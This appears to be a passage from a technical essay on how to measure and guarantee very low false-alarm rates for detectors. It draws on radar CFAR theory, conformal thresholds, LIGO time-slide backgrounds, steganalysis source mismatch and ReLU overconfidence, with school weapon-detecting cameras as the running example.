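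The scores a deep network gives to single inputs may not be Gaussian even in the bulk of their distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often small language models produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when the inputs come from a fully specified distribution. The probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Fitting a Gaussian to the relevant scores worked barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

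*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer methods on models of one, two and four layers. These models are small enough to measure the true probabilities by brute force, using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the rare token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method recombined parts of the network's internal activity as if they were independent, and it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. The paper's own method was less biased overall, although it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens. It assumes a distribution for the internal activity, and its error was typically five times as large with a Gaussian distribution as with a heavier-tailed one.

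A language model's choice of a token resembles a security alarm in that a network's score exceeds a threshold on a very small share of inputs. These experiments were easier than the detection problem in one respect, because the researchers knew the input distribution exactly.

### Unknown noise defeats even an ideal classifier

A larger network and more training data alone would not overcome these problems. Training a network approximates an ideal classifier, one that makes the fewest errors possible on the mix of examples it was built for. Diskin and colleagues proved that even this classifier does not have the CFAR property when a nuisance parameter is unknown.

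Their theorem compares the ideal classifier's score with that of the generalized likelihood ratio test, the one that divides by its own estimate of the noise. With many independent readings and a weak signal,

ideal score → generalized likelihood ratio score + a term that depends on the nuisance parameter

This holds for any mix of signal strengths and noise levels that gives some weight to the true values. The extra term does not depend on the particular readings. If there is no nuisance parameter, the term is a constant, and adjusting the threshold offsets it. Otherwise, it moves all the scores up or down as conditions change.

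Their running example is again a constant signal A in Gaussian noise of unknown power σ². If the signal strengths in the training mix have standard deviation s, the ideal score for n readings approaches

T = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (x₁² + … + xₙ²) + ln [(x₁² + … + xₙ²) / (n²s²)]

The first term is the generalized likelihood ratio score. The sum of squares in the second term is close to nσ², so the second term is about ln [σ²/(ns²)] and grows with the noise power.

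The second term arises because A is unknown, so an ideal classifier averages the probability of the data over the values of A in the training mix. For large n, only values within about σ/√n of the best estimate fit the data well. The average is therefore roughly the probability at the best estimate multiplied by the share of the mix in this range, which is proportional to σ/(s√n). The second term is twice the logarithm of that factor. When the noise is strong, more values of A fit the data, so averaging lowers the probability of the data under the target hypothesis less, and the score is higher even if there is no target.

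Suppose an engineer sets the threshold on a quiet day for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Without a target, the first term behaves like the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so the threshold has to be 10.83 above the quiet-day value of the second term. If the noise power then rises a hundredfold, the second term increases by ln 100, or 4.61. The first term now needs to exceed only 6.22 to cause a false positive, so the false-positive rate rises to 1.3 in 100.

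The table shows the false-positive rate at other noise levels for the ideal classifier, the generalized test, and the squared sum of the readings without noise correction. All three thresholds give a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the quiet day.

| Noise power | Uncorrected sum | Ideal classifier | Generalized likelihood ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 times | 10% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
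| 10 times | 30% | 0.35% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 74% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The ideal classifier learns most of the correction, so its false-positive rate rises only a little faster than the square root of the noise power. It does not learn the rest because its objective counts errors over all noise levels together and does not require the false alarms to be spread evenly among them. Even so, its ROC curve at any one noise level is about as good as that of the generalized test.

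Real networks behave in the same way. In *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022) simulated many detection problems and found that the learned detectors were usually about as accurate as the classical ones, but that most were not CFAR. In one experiment, the standard deviation of the noise varied only between 0.5 and 1. One of the network's four inputs was the variance of the readings, so it had the information it needed to correct for the noise, but its false-positive rate still changed significantly with the noise level. In a later experiment, Diskin and colleagues gave a network 20 target-free samples to estimate an unknown pattern of correlated noise from. The network was more accurate than Kelly's detector but far from CFAR.

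The theorem assumes many independent readings from a known family of distributions, and a technical condition that separates information about the target from information about the noise. A photograph of a corridor does not meet these assumptions, so the theorem does not predict how a gun detector's false-positive rate will vary. It does show that training a network better does not guarantee a steadier rate.

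### Is learning at fault, or the missing model?

There is a good case for learned detectors. When neither hypothesis has unknown parameters, the ideal classifier is equivalent to the likelihood ratio test. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) builds on the fact that any score that always rises with the ratio of the two densities gives an equivalent test. The mix of examples in the training data determines the threshold. Diskin and colleagues explain that a classifier that minimizes its errors raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds the ratio of target-free examples to examples with a target.

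In the earlier problem of 100 readings and a known signal half as large as the noise, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of examples with and without the signal raises an alarm when the sum of the readings is more than 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Its false-positive rate is 0.62%. If only one training example in a million contained the signal, the threshold would be 5.26 standard deviations and the rate about 7 in 100 million. Both rates can be calculated from the bell curve even though the detector was learned. On this view, the same calculation can't be done for image detectors because nobody has a null model for images, not because the detectors are learned.

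*Learning a model of non-stationary nuisances with non-local correlations for object detection* (2026) supports this view with a working design. The design learns a model of the background that hides faint sources, then applies a generalized likelihood ratio test. If the background is Gaussian, as the paper assumes, the score without a source follows the standard bell curve at every position in the image, so one threshold gives the same computed false-positive rate everywhere.

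Braca and colleagues show that some of the benefit remains without a null model, provided that each decision rests on many observations. They use target-free samples to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a learned score, then set the threshold from the bell curve with those values. In their simulations the false-positive rate was accurate even for realistic numbers of observations, and they also tested the theory on recordings from a marine radar. This is still the curve-fitting shortcut, although here a theorem justifies it. The theorem describes the limit as the number of observations grows, so it does not guarantee an accurate false-positive rate at one in a million with 20 or 100 observations. A weapon detector that has to judge a single frame does not have a long series of independent observations to average.

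The theorem about ideal classifiers also counts against this defense. The running example has a null model, Gaussian noise whose only unknown is its power. A classical test keeps the false-positive rate constant whatever the power, but the ideal classifier does not, so the problem in this example is the training objective.

Fixing how often each noise level occurs would make the hypotheses fully specified again. The ideal classifier would then have a single false-positive rate, averaged over the noise levels. If half of all days are quiet and half have a hundred times the noise power, the threshold in the example gives an average rate of about 0.7%. A site where every day is noisy would have nearly twice that rate, and a site where every day is quiet would have about a seventh of it.

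This second fault is easier to correct than the first, since Diskin and colleagues brought the false-positive rate close to constant by adding a penalty to the training objective. But their method requires simulated data in which the engineer controls the nuisance parameter. With camera images, the nuisance parameters include lighting, lenses, compression, clothing and whatever people are carrying, and nobody has a complete list.

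## How low a rate can testing establish?

Without a formula for a detector's false-positive rate, researchers have to measure it. The lowest rate a test can establish depends mainly on how many independent inputs it uses.

### A test with no false alarms

Suppose a detector examines n independent target-free inputs and raises no alarm. If its true false-positive rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

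(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The table shows how many inputs a test needs.

| Rate to establish | No false alarms, 95% confidence | No false alarms, 99% confidence | One false alarm, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

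The last row matters because aviation uses targets of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures.

A detector has to be much better than the target to pass such a test reliably. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 inputs without a false alarm. For a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000. A larger test that allows a few false alarms is less likely to fail a good detector.

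The formula requires independent inputs, so collecting billions of images is not enough. At one frame per second, the 9,500 cameras in the Maryland school district would record three billion frames in less than four days, but those frames would show the same corridors over and over.

### Copies of one image

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compares invisible watermarks, which are patterns hidden in images, audio or video to identify their origin. A false positive here means finding a watermark in unmarked content. The paper's target was a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and it calculates that showing this would take 3,688 independent sources without a false positive. This is more than the 2,995 in the table because the paper uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the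 probability (1 − 0.001)^n must fall to 0.025 instead of 0.05.

They had 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips. Even with no false positives, the same calculation gives upper limits on the false-positive rate of 4.2%, 7.7% and 46%. Small samples can still reveal a high false-positive rate. The built-in detectors of TrustMark, a family of watermarks, raised false alarms on 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images.

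The benchmark also ran each decoder on three altered versions of every image (compressed, shrunk and cropped) and compared each result with 50 unrelated watermark messages, for a total of 17,000 image comparisons. If these were independent trials and none produced a false match, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 0.02%, well below the target. But Kazempourradi and his coauthors counted each image only once, because altered copies of the same image tend to give the same result.

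Suppose 1 image in 1,000 fools a detector in every version of that image. A test on 3,000 different images has a 95% chance of including at least one such image. A test on 300 images in ten versions each also has 3,000 trials, but only a 26% chance of including one.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Target-free samples can also be used to choose the threshold. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, used positive samples in the same way to limit the share of fires that cameras miss. With the classes swapped, the method limits the false-positive rate to a target α:

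1. Run the detector on n target-free samples and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Calculate m = α(n + 1), rounded down.
3. Raise an alarm on any later input that scores above the m-th highest.

If the samples and later target-free inputs are exchangeable (new cameras or weather can break this condition), a new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the top m is therefore at most m/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 999 samples and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

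The same rule can be written in terms of a conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if an input's p-value is at most α. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration samples, and an input gets it only by scoring higher than all of them. A p-value of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration samples.

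The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, so the true rate for any particular set may be above the target. With 999 samples and a target of 1%, the true rate is above 1% for 46% of possible sets.

Sandireddy's experiment shows the same kind of variation. He randomly split 4,306 test images in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring missed fires on the other. Across two detectors, three ways of scoring an image and three targets, the average miss rate was always at or just below the target. But the miss rate varied by about one percentage point between splits, so a single split could exceed the target. The guarantee also applies only to the whole mix of images. With a 5% target, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without fire.

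The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, by Tong, Feng and Li, gives a guarantee for the set in hand. Its user chooses a small probability δ of ending up with a rate above α. If the threshold is the m-th highest score and scores vary continuously, that probability is

P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to m − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. This is the probability that fewer than m of the n samples fall in the top share α of the score distribution. The algorithm picks the largest m that keeps it at or below δ. For 999 samples and a target of 1%, the two rules compare as follows:

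| Rule | Threshold | Average rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 46% |
| Umbrella, δ = 5% | 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The stricter guarantee requires more data and results in fewer detections. With m = 1, the sum is (1 − α)^n, as in the test with no false alarms. For a target of 0.1%, the umbrella algorithm therefore needs at least 2,995 samples, while the conformal rule needs 999. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of detectors separately, but the stricter one is more useful to a school with one detector and one calibration set.

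### Estimating beyond the highest score

Neither rule can set a threshold for a rate much lower than 1/n, because the sample contains no scores that high. Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For a wide class of distributions, the part of the tail above a high level u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

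The analyst estimates the scale s and the shape ξ from the highest scores. The tail becomes exponential as ξ approaches 0 and is heavier than exponential when ξ is positive.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 target-free scores, fits the curve to the top 100 and estimates ξ = 0. For a rate of one in a million, the threshold has to be 9.21s above u. But with 100 scores, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.1. If the true value of ξ is 0.1, this threshold gives a rate of about 15 in a million.

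Like a learned density model, the fitted curve also misses any rare cause of false alarms that does not appear in the sample.

Importance splitting avoids extrapolation by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the target-free distribution and find the level that 10% of their scores exceed.
2. Keep those 100 inputs and replace the other 900 with randomly altered copies of them. The alterations must preserve the target-free distribution above that level.
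3. Repeat until the level reaches the alarm threshold.

If this takes six rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where the copies are independent, the typical error is about 23%. Counting alarms among ordinary samples would require about 18.5 million inputs to reach the same accuracy.

The method requires a target-free distribution to sample from, which exists for simulated radar noise but not for photographs. An image generator could replace it, but the estimate would then apply to the generator's images. Splitting also works poorly if scores do not rise gradually toward the threshold, or if false alarms come from several unrelated kinds of input. In the second case, the copies may all converge on one kind and miss the others.

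### Manufacturing target-free data

Gravitational-wave astronomers can measure very low false-alarm rates because they can manufacture target-free data. LIGO's two observatories, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, are built to detect tiny distortions of space from events such as black-hole mergers. Besides Gaussian noise, their recordings contain short disturbances called glitches, which occur up to several times a minute. According to Gebhard and colleagues, one common type, the blip, tends to look like the merger of two intermediate-mass black holes.

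A test on simulated Gaussian noise would miss false alarms caused by glitches. In *The response of the Convolutional Neural Network to the transient noise*, Zhan, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained a network on data without glitches, then tested it on simulated ones. The network rejected most of them, but for glitches in the same frequency range as real signals, the false-alarm probability could exceed 30%. They considered it unrealistic to add every kind of glitch to the training data.

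Astronomers use real noise and shift one observatory's recording in time, as PyCBC does, so that no real gravitational wave can appear in both observatories' recordings at once. Each new shift produces another stretch of artificial data with real glitches.

For the first detection, in September 2015, *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) turned 384 hours of recordings into 608,000 years of background, which takes about 14 million shifts. Nothing in the background was as loud as the signal, so the paper could give only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, about 5 per million years. Later in 2016, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* lowered the limit to 0.6 per million years with three times as much data. Tripling the data allows three times as many shifts, each producing three times as much background, so the total grows about ninefold.

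The method assumes that noise at the two sites is independent, as *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) points out. A disturbance that reached both sites together could cause a kind of false alarm that shifted data do not contain. Real signals left in the recordings can pair with noise at the other site, which raises the estimated false-alarm rate. This error is safer, though it may hide some genuine events.

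*Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes a second search, with 67,400 years of background. Its false-alarm rates did not vary with the length of the shift or with when the data were recorded. In one class of candidates, however, blips produced a tail of loud false alarms, about one per century. A curve fitted only to the more frequent false alarms could easily have missed that tail.

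More shifts do not improve the estimate indefinitely, because they all reuse the same glitches. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, derived the relative error of the estimated rate:

relative error ≈ √[(1/R + p + q) / K]

Here R is the number of shifts, p and q are the two detectors' probabilities of registering an event in a given short time bin, and K is the average number of chance coincidences in the unshifted data. Adding shifts reduces only the 1/R term.

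The paper's example is a four-month run with a false-alarm rate of one per three years. If both detectors register events equally often, the error is 32% with 100 shifts and levels off at 2% after about 20,000. If one detector registers only a single event in the run, the error stays near 100% however many shifts there are, because one event gives a poor estimate of how often such events occur, and pairing it with more noise from the other detector does not improve that estimate. The same caution applies to the 200 billion iris comparisons, which came from only 632,500 irises.

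### What learned searches have measured

In 2019, Gebhard and colleagues argued that neural networks alone could not support a claim of detection. A false-positive rate measured on a test set is a single number for the whole network, so a faint candidate and a very loud one would be assigned the same significance. The rate may also not hold for real recordings, where signals are much rarer than in artificial test examples. In their data set, examples with a signal outnumbered those without by three to one. They recommended using networks to flag moments for conventional methods to examine.

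This is a sound objection to using a network's yes-or-no answers alone. But researchers can also use the network's output to rank candidates, then use time-shifted data to measure how often noise ranks as high as a given candidate. PyCBC's loudness score has to be calibrated the same way, since its raw values have no statistical meaning either.

In *Real-Time Detection of Unmodeled Gravitational-Wave Transients Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Skliris, Norman and Sutton (2021) measured false-alarm rates using recordings from August 2017. They multiplied the outputs of two networks and found that a combined score of 0.30 corresponded to one false alarm a year. Networks trained in the same way had different false-alarm curves, so a measured rate applies only to the trained network that was tested, even if others share its design. Their search also missed all five black-hole mergers known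 from that month, which were too faint for it to detect.

Later searches had far more background. In *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers*, Marx, Benoit and colleagues (2025) applied a network called Aframe to 202 days of recordings and used time shifts to produce 100 years of background. Aframe examines a 1.5-second window four times a second, so 100 years contain about 12.6 billion overlapping windows. It identified 38 events from the main catalog as probably real, and 27 of them scored higher than anything in the background. For those 27, the background gives only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. By the 3/n rule, that limit is about 3 per century at 95% confidence, if the shifted stretches count as independent.

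In *A Search for Binary Black Hole Mergers in LIGO O1–O3 Data*, Silver, Krastev and Berger (2025) combined ten networks and produced about 100 years of background from 100 shifts of the data. The background contained 6,273 false alarms, or about 63 per shift. The unshifted data contained 57 candidates that were not in the catalog, close to the number of false alarms expected from the shifts.

For signals louder than anything in the background, Silver and colleagues extended the measured curve with a fitted power law. This gave one event a false-alarm rate of 1 in 350,000 years, a period 3,500 times the length of the background. They had no data to check the curve that far out. They acknowledge that such rates may be too low, and capped them at 1 in 100 years when comparing their search with Aframe.

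A measured rate can also go out of date. The search in *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) used 100 time shifts to turn one week of recordings into about 1.5 years of background. Its score distribution drifted over time, so the researchers regularly collected new background.

Aframe ran live during the second half of LIGO's fourth observing run, which ended in 2025. The threshold for public alerts in that run was one false alarm a month. *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aframe contributed to 23 public alerts. Conventional searches also found all 23 events, so none of these alerts depended on Aframe alone.

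Gupta and colleagues extended Aframe to merging neutron stars, with 10 years of background from recordings they did not use in training. Noise can cause a false alarm in either this search or the one for black holes that runs alongside it, so they double every rate. The lowest rate they report is therefore one in five years. *MADGRAV* (2026), a search for unusual signals, estimates a similar factor, mostly between 1.86 and 1.97, from its own background. It also splits the data in half and ranks the candidates in each half with a model fitted to the other, so that no model ranks an event it was fitted to.

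Time shifts do not work when only one detector is running, as in about 30% of the observing time in LIGO's first two runs. In *Neural network time-series classifiers for gravitational-wave searches in single-detector periods*, Trovato, Chassande-Mottin and colleagues (2023) trained three networks for such periods. They aimed for two false alarms a day, whereas a false-positive rate of 1% per one-second segment would mean 864 a day. All three networks flagged the same segment, from January 4, 2016. It is compatible with a merger of black holes of about 51 and 24 solar masses, but an earlier search had rejected it as noise, and the team could not establish its significance to the usual standard.

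A security camera is in much the same position as a single gravitational-wave detector. Adding a second camera in the same corridor would not make time shifts work, because both cameras would record the same umbrella and raise false alarms at the same time. Shifting one recording would remove those coincidences and make the estimated false-alarm rate too low.

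## What happens to the rate on inputs unlike the test data?

A measured false-positive rate applies to inputs like those in the test. Non-nominal inputs are those outside the conditions of a detector's training and testing. They come in four broad kinds, and a school gun detector could meet all of them:

- A different mix of familiar cases. The test images included umbrellas, but it rains more often at the new school.
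- A changed sensor or processing chain. A new camera, or a software update to an old one, sharpens or compresses the picture differently.
- An unfamiliar kind of object. A student carries a clarinet, and no training or test image contained one.
- An input far from all training data. A faulty camera produces patterns that no working camera would.

### How much a shift can change the rate

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that trigger an alarm are one such set, so

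new rate ≤ old rate + total variation distance

If the guaranteed rate is one in a million and the distance is 0.001, the new rate can be as high as 0.001001, about a thousand times the guarantee. This would happen if one harmless image in 1,000 now showed a clarinet and the detector mistook every clarinet for a rifle. At one frame per second, a camera would go from one false alarm every 278 hours to one about every 17 minutes. A check of 100 independent images from the new site would probably miss the change, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would show a clarinet.

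The limit is much tighter if the new inputs are only a remix of the old ones. If no harmless input is more than c times as likely as before, then

new rate ≤ c × old rate

Suppose it rained in 10% of the test images and rains in 50% of those at the new school. Rainy images are five times as common and dry ones are rarer, so the overall false-positive rate can rise at most fivefold. The actual increase is usually smaller. If the rate is 4 in a million in the rain and 0.67 in a million otherwise, the overall rate rises from 1 to 2.3 in a million.

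No such limit applies to the clarinet, because an object that was absent from the test data is infinitely more likely now. If all but a share δ of the new inputs obey the limit c, the new rate is at most δ plus c times the old rate. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million therefore requires assuming that unfamiliar inputs that trigger alarms are about that rare too. Checking this assumption for photographs would take millions of new samples, and anyone who had those could measure the rate again instead.

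### Averages and subgroups

Even if the inputs don't shift, a guarantee on the average rate need not hold for every subgroup. An average of 0.1% over 100 equally busy cameras allows a rate of 10% at one camera and zero at the others. Counting only that camera's inputs is an extreme change of mix, with c = 100. Sandireddy's fire detectors had a mild form of this problem with smoke, and the rate in face matching is well known to differ between demographic groups.

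The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. This works, but someone has to define the groups in advance, and each group needs its own calibration set. If a target rate of 0.1% takes 999 samples per group, then fifty cameras in four kinds of lighting make 200 groups and would need about 200,000 samples.

Ideally, the guarantee would cover every single input. No harmless image, however unusual, would have more than a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, whatever distribution harmless images follow. (The chance comes from the random choice of calibration samples.) No useful detector can offer this, for a simple reason:

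1. Pick any image, such as one of a rifle, and suppose it turns up among harmless inputs once in a trillion. It might be a photograph of a very good toy.
2. A calibration set of a thousand images would almost never contain it. The detector would therefore nearly always end up with the same threshold as if the image never occurred among harmless inputs.
3. To keep the guarantee, the detector must have no more than about a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm on that image.
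4. The same argument applies to every other image, so the detector would catch only about 0.1% of weapons.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved results of this kind for statistical prediction. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani then studied a weaker guarantee, which covers every subgroup above a minimum size, and found that no method does much better than lowering the overall target. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 0.1% in every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of inputs would require an overall target of 0.001%, and so at least 99,999 calibration samples. These results apply to guarantees that assume nothing about the distribution of inputs, and an engineer who can make such assumptions, as in radar, can do better.

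### Another camera, another filter

A change of camera or processing chain can matter a lot in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. A typical hiding method changes some pixel values by a single step, too little for anyone to see. The detector has to find traces of those changes in the image's noise, which also contains traces of the camera and any editing program used. A false positive is a clean image that the detector flags.

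Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, reviewed 102 papers on the problem. They explain that hiding a message often changes an image's statistics much less than switching to another image source does. A detector can therefore wrongly flag nearly all clean images from a new source.

In *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019) trained detectors on BOSS, a collection of images from seven cameras. They tested the detectors on clean images from BOSS and two other collections. The table shows each detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images it flagged.

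| Detector trained on BOSS | BOSS | BOWS2 | ALASKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, uncompressed images | 25.6% | 82.8% | 69.3% |
| SRNet, a deep network, uncompressed images | 37.2% | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Hand-designed features, JPEG images | 1.8% | 2.2% | 11.4% |

The rates in the first row are based on 5,000 clean images per collection, and those in the other rows on 500. Some rates are high even on BOSS because detection was hard in the uncompressed images and the detectors were designed to make few errors overall rather than few false positives. The JPEG detector is closer to something an investigator might use, and its false-positive rate rose sixfold on ALASKA.

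On BOWS2, the detector in the first row flagged 96% of the images that contained a message, but it also flagged 82.8% of the clean ones. A test on only the images with messages would have made it look excellent. The rise in its false-positive rate from 25.6% to 82.8% implies that the total variation distance between the clean images of the two collections is at least about 0.57. That is hundreds of times the 0.001 in the clarinet example, even though both collections consist of ordinary photographs.

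A difference in image-processing software alone can raise a detector's error rate. In *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, Giboulot, Bas and colleagues processed the same raw photographs in different ways and trained a deep network on each version. One comparison used photographs from a Canon camera and varied only the demosaicking, the step that fills in the colors each pixel on the sensor did not record. A network trained on the first version had an error rate of 0.1% on that version and 49.5% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained on the second version had an error rate of only 1.5% on that version.

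The error rate in that study is the average of the false-positive and miss rates at the best possible threshold for each test set, so resetting the threshold for the new images would not have helped. The scores no longer separated clean images from the rest, whereas on a noisy day a radar's only problem is its threshold.

A classifier can even do worse than guessing. In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2022), a simple linear classifier trained on images without denoising had an error rate of 5% on such images and 77% on images that differed only in having the strongest denoising.

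Varied training data helps considerably. When Giboulot and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of all the processing methods, its error rate stayed within 6 percentage points of a specialized network's, with no more training images. But the test included only methods from that mix. Abecidan and colleagues tested networks on Flickr pictures, whose processing was unknown. A network trained on 64,000 images from the very diverse ALASKA collection had an error rate 19 points above that of a network trained on Flickr pictures. The gap was 10 points for a network trained on 11,000 images from a few carefully chosen processing methods, but that network did worse than the ALASKA one on another test collection.

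Another approach is to make the training photographs resemble those from the new source. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, used 500 unlabeled pictures from a single Flickr user to learn a small image filter that gives other photographs similar noise patterns. They then trained a detector on the filtered photographs. When they matched only the JPEG compression settings, error rates for three users were 30 to 45 percentage points higher than those of a detector trained on each user's own pictures. The filter cut the gap to 6 to 9 points for two users, but only to 24 to 27 for the third. The method assumes that the investigator knows how the messages were hidden and that all the pictures went through the same processing.

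Newer detectors still have this problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them in *Stego Battlefield* and found that detection was near-perfect on familiar kinds of images but dropped severely on new image collections and new hiding methods.

Steganalysis is an extreme case because its signal is very weak. Mallet and colleagues point out that in most other uses of machine learning, the camera and the processing matter less than whether the object is present. A rifle fills many pixels and still looks like a rifle after denoising, so we should not expect gun detectors to have the same error rates. These rates are a closer guide for detectors that depend on faint traces, such as the camera fingerprints that image processing in newer phones disturbed.

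### Inputs far from all training data

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, whose nonlinear step sets negative numbers to zero, can be highly confident on inputs that look nothing like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If we multiply almost any input x by a growing number α, the network's confidence in one of its classes approaches 1.

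The proof follows the input outward along a straight line:

1. A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions of inputs.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. The line therefore changes regions only finitely many times and then stays in the last one forever.
3. In that last region, the network's score for class k is αs_k + a_k, where the slope s_k and the constant a_k do not depend on α.
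4. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α. Its confidence is 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes), which approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which the two steepest slopes are equal.

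A tiny network with two classes, "weapon" and "harmless", shows all the possibilities. It has two inputs, neither of them ever negative, and the weapon score minus the harmless score is

D = 3 max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1

The confidence that the input is a weapon is 1/(1 + e^(−D)). The table shows how this confidence changes as three inputs grow.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | D after scaling by α | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
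|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2α − 1 | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| (1, 2) | −3α − 1 | 1.8% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The third input lies in one of the exceptional directions. The network becomes certain that the second input is harmless, so certainty does not always cause false positives. The theorem does not determine which class the network becomes certain of, so a detector's false-positive rate far from the training data could be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on the direction in which the inputs lie.

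Temperature scaling does not fix this overconfidence, because it divides all the scores by a constant, so the same confidence occurs at a larger α. Changing the network's design can help. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centered on the training examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network for each input, prevents arbitrarily high confidence by keeping the scores bounded. Batch normalization may not, because it keeps the scores bounded only for the training data.

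The theorem does not fully apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up forever. To test whether networks are still overconfident within this limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training data. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Overconfidence on strange images is therefore common in practice, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

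Their remedy was to train the network on noise images as well, and to push down its confidence both on each noise image and on the most confidently classified image nearby. They tested it on a network that recognizes ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images:

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted as familiar, normal training | Accepted as familiar, with noise training |
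|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Similar photographs of other objects | 72% | 71% |

The remedy worked on images that looked nothing like the training data but barely helped with photographs of new objects. The theorem also still applied, because the repaired network was still a ReLU network. Scaling up noise could still make it 99.9% confident, though the median scaling factor required rose from 8 to 45.

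Rashid and colleagues removed the effect by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's last internal values, with positive weights. Squares grow faster than the values, so the extra class eventually gets the highest score as an input is scaled up. In the tiny network above, the two internal values are h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂). If the harmless score is fixed at zero and the extra class has the score 0.1(h₁² + h₂²) − 5, the extra class overtakes "weapon" when the input (1, 0) is multiplied by about 12. At a factor of 10, the network still classifies the input as "weapon" with 98% confidence. The proof covers only inputs far enough from the training data, which excludes a clarinet in a school corridor. For nearby cases like this, they rely on training the extra class with examples of unfamiliar images.

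### Does a second detector for unfamiliar inputs help?

Another option is to screen inputs with a separate filter that recognizes unfamiliar ones, which is called out-of-distribution detection. If the system ignores alarms on the inputs that the filter rejects, the false-positive rate will fall or stay the same. The filter's usefulness depends on how far the rate falls and how many correct alarms are ignored too.

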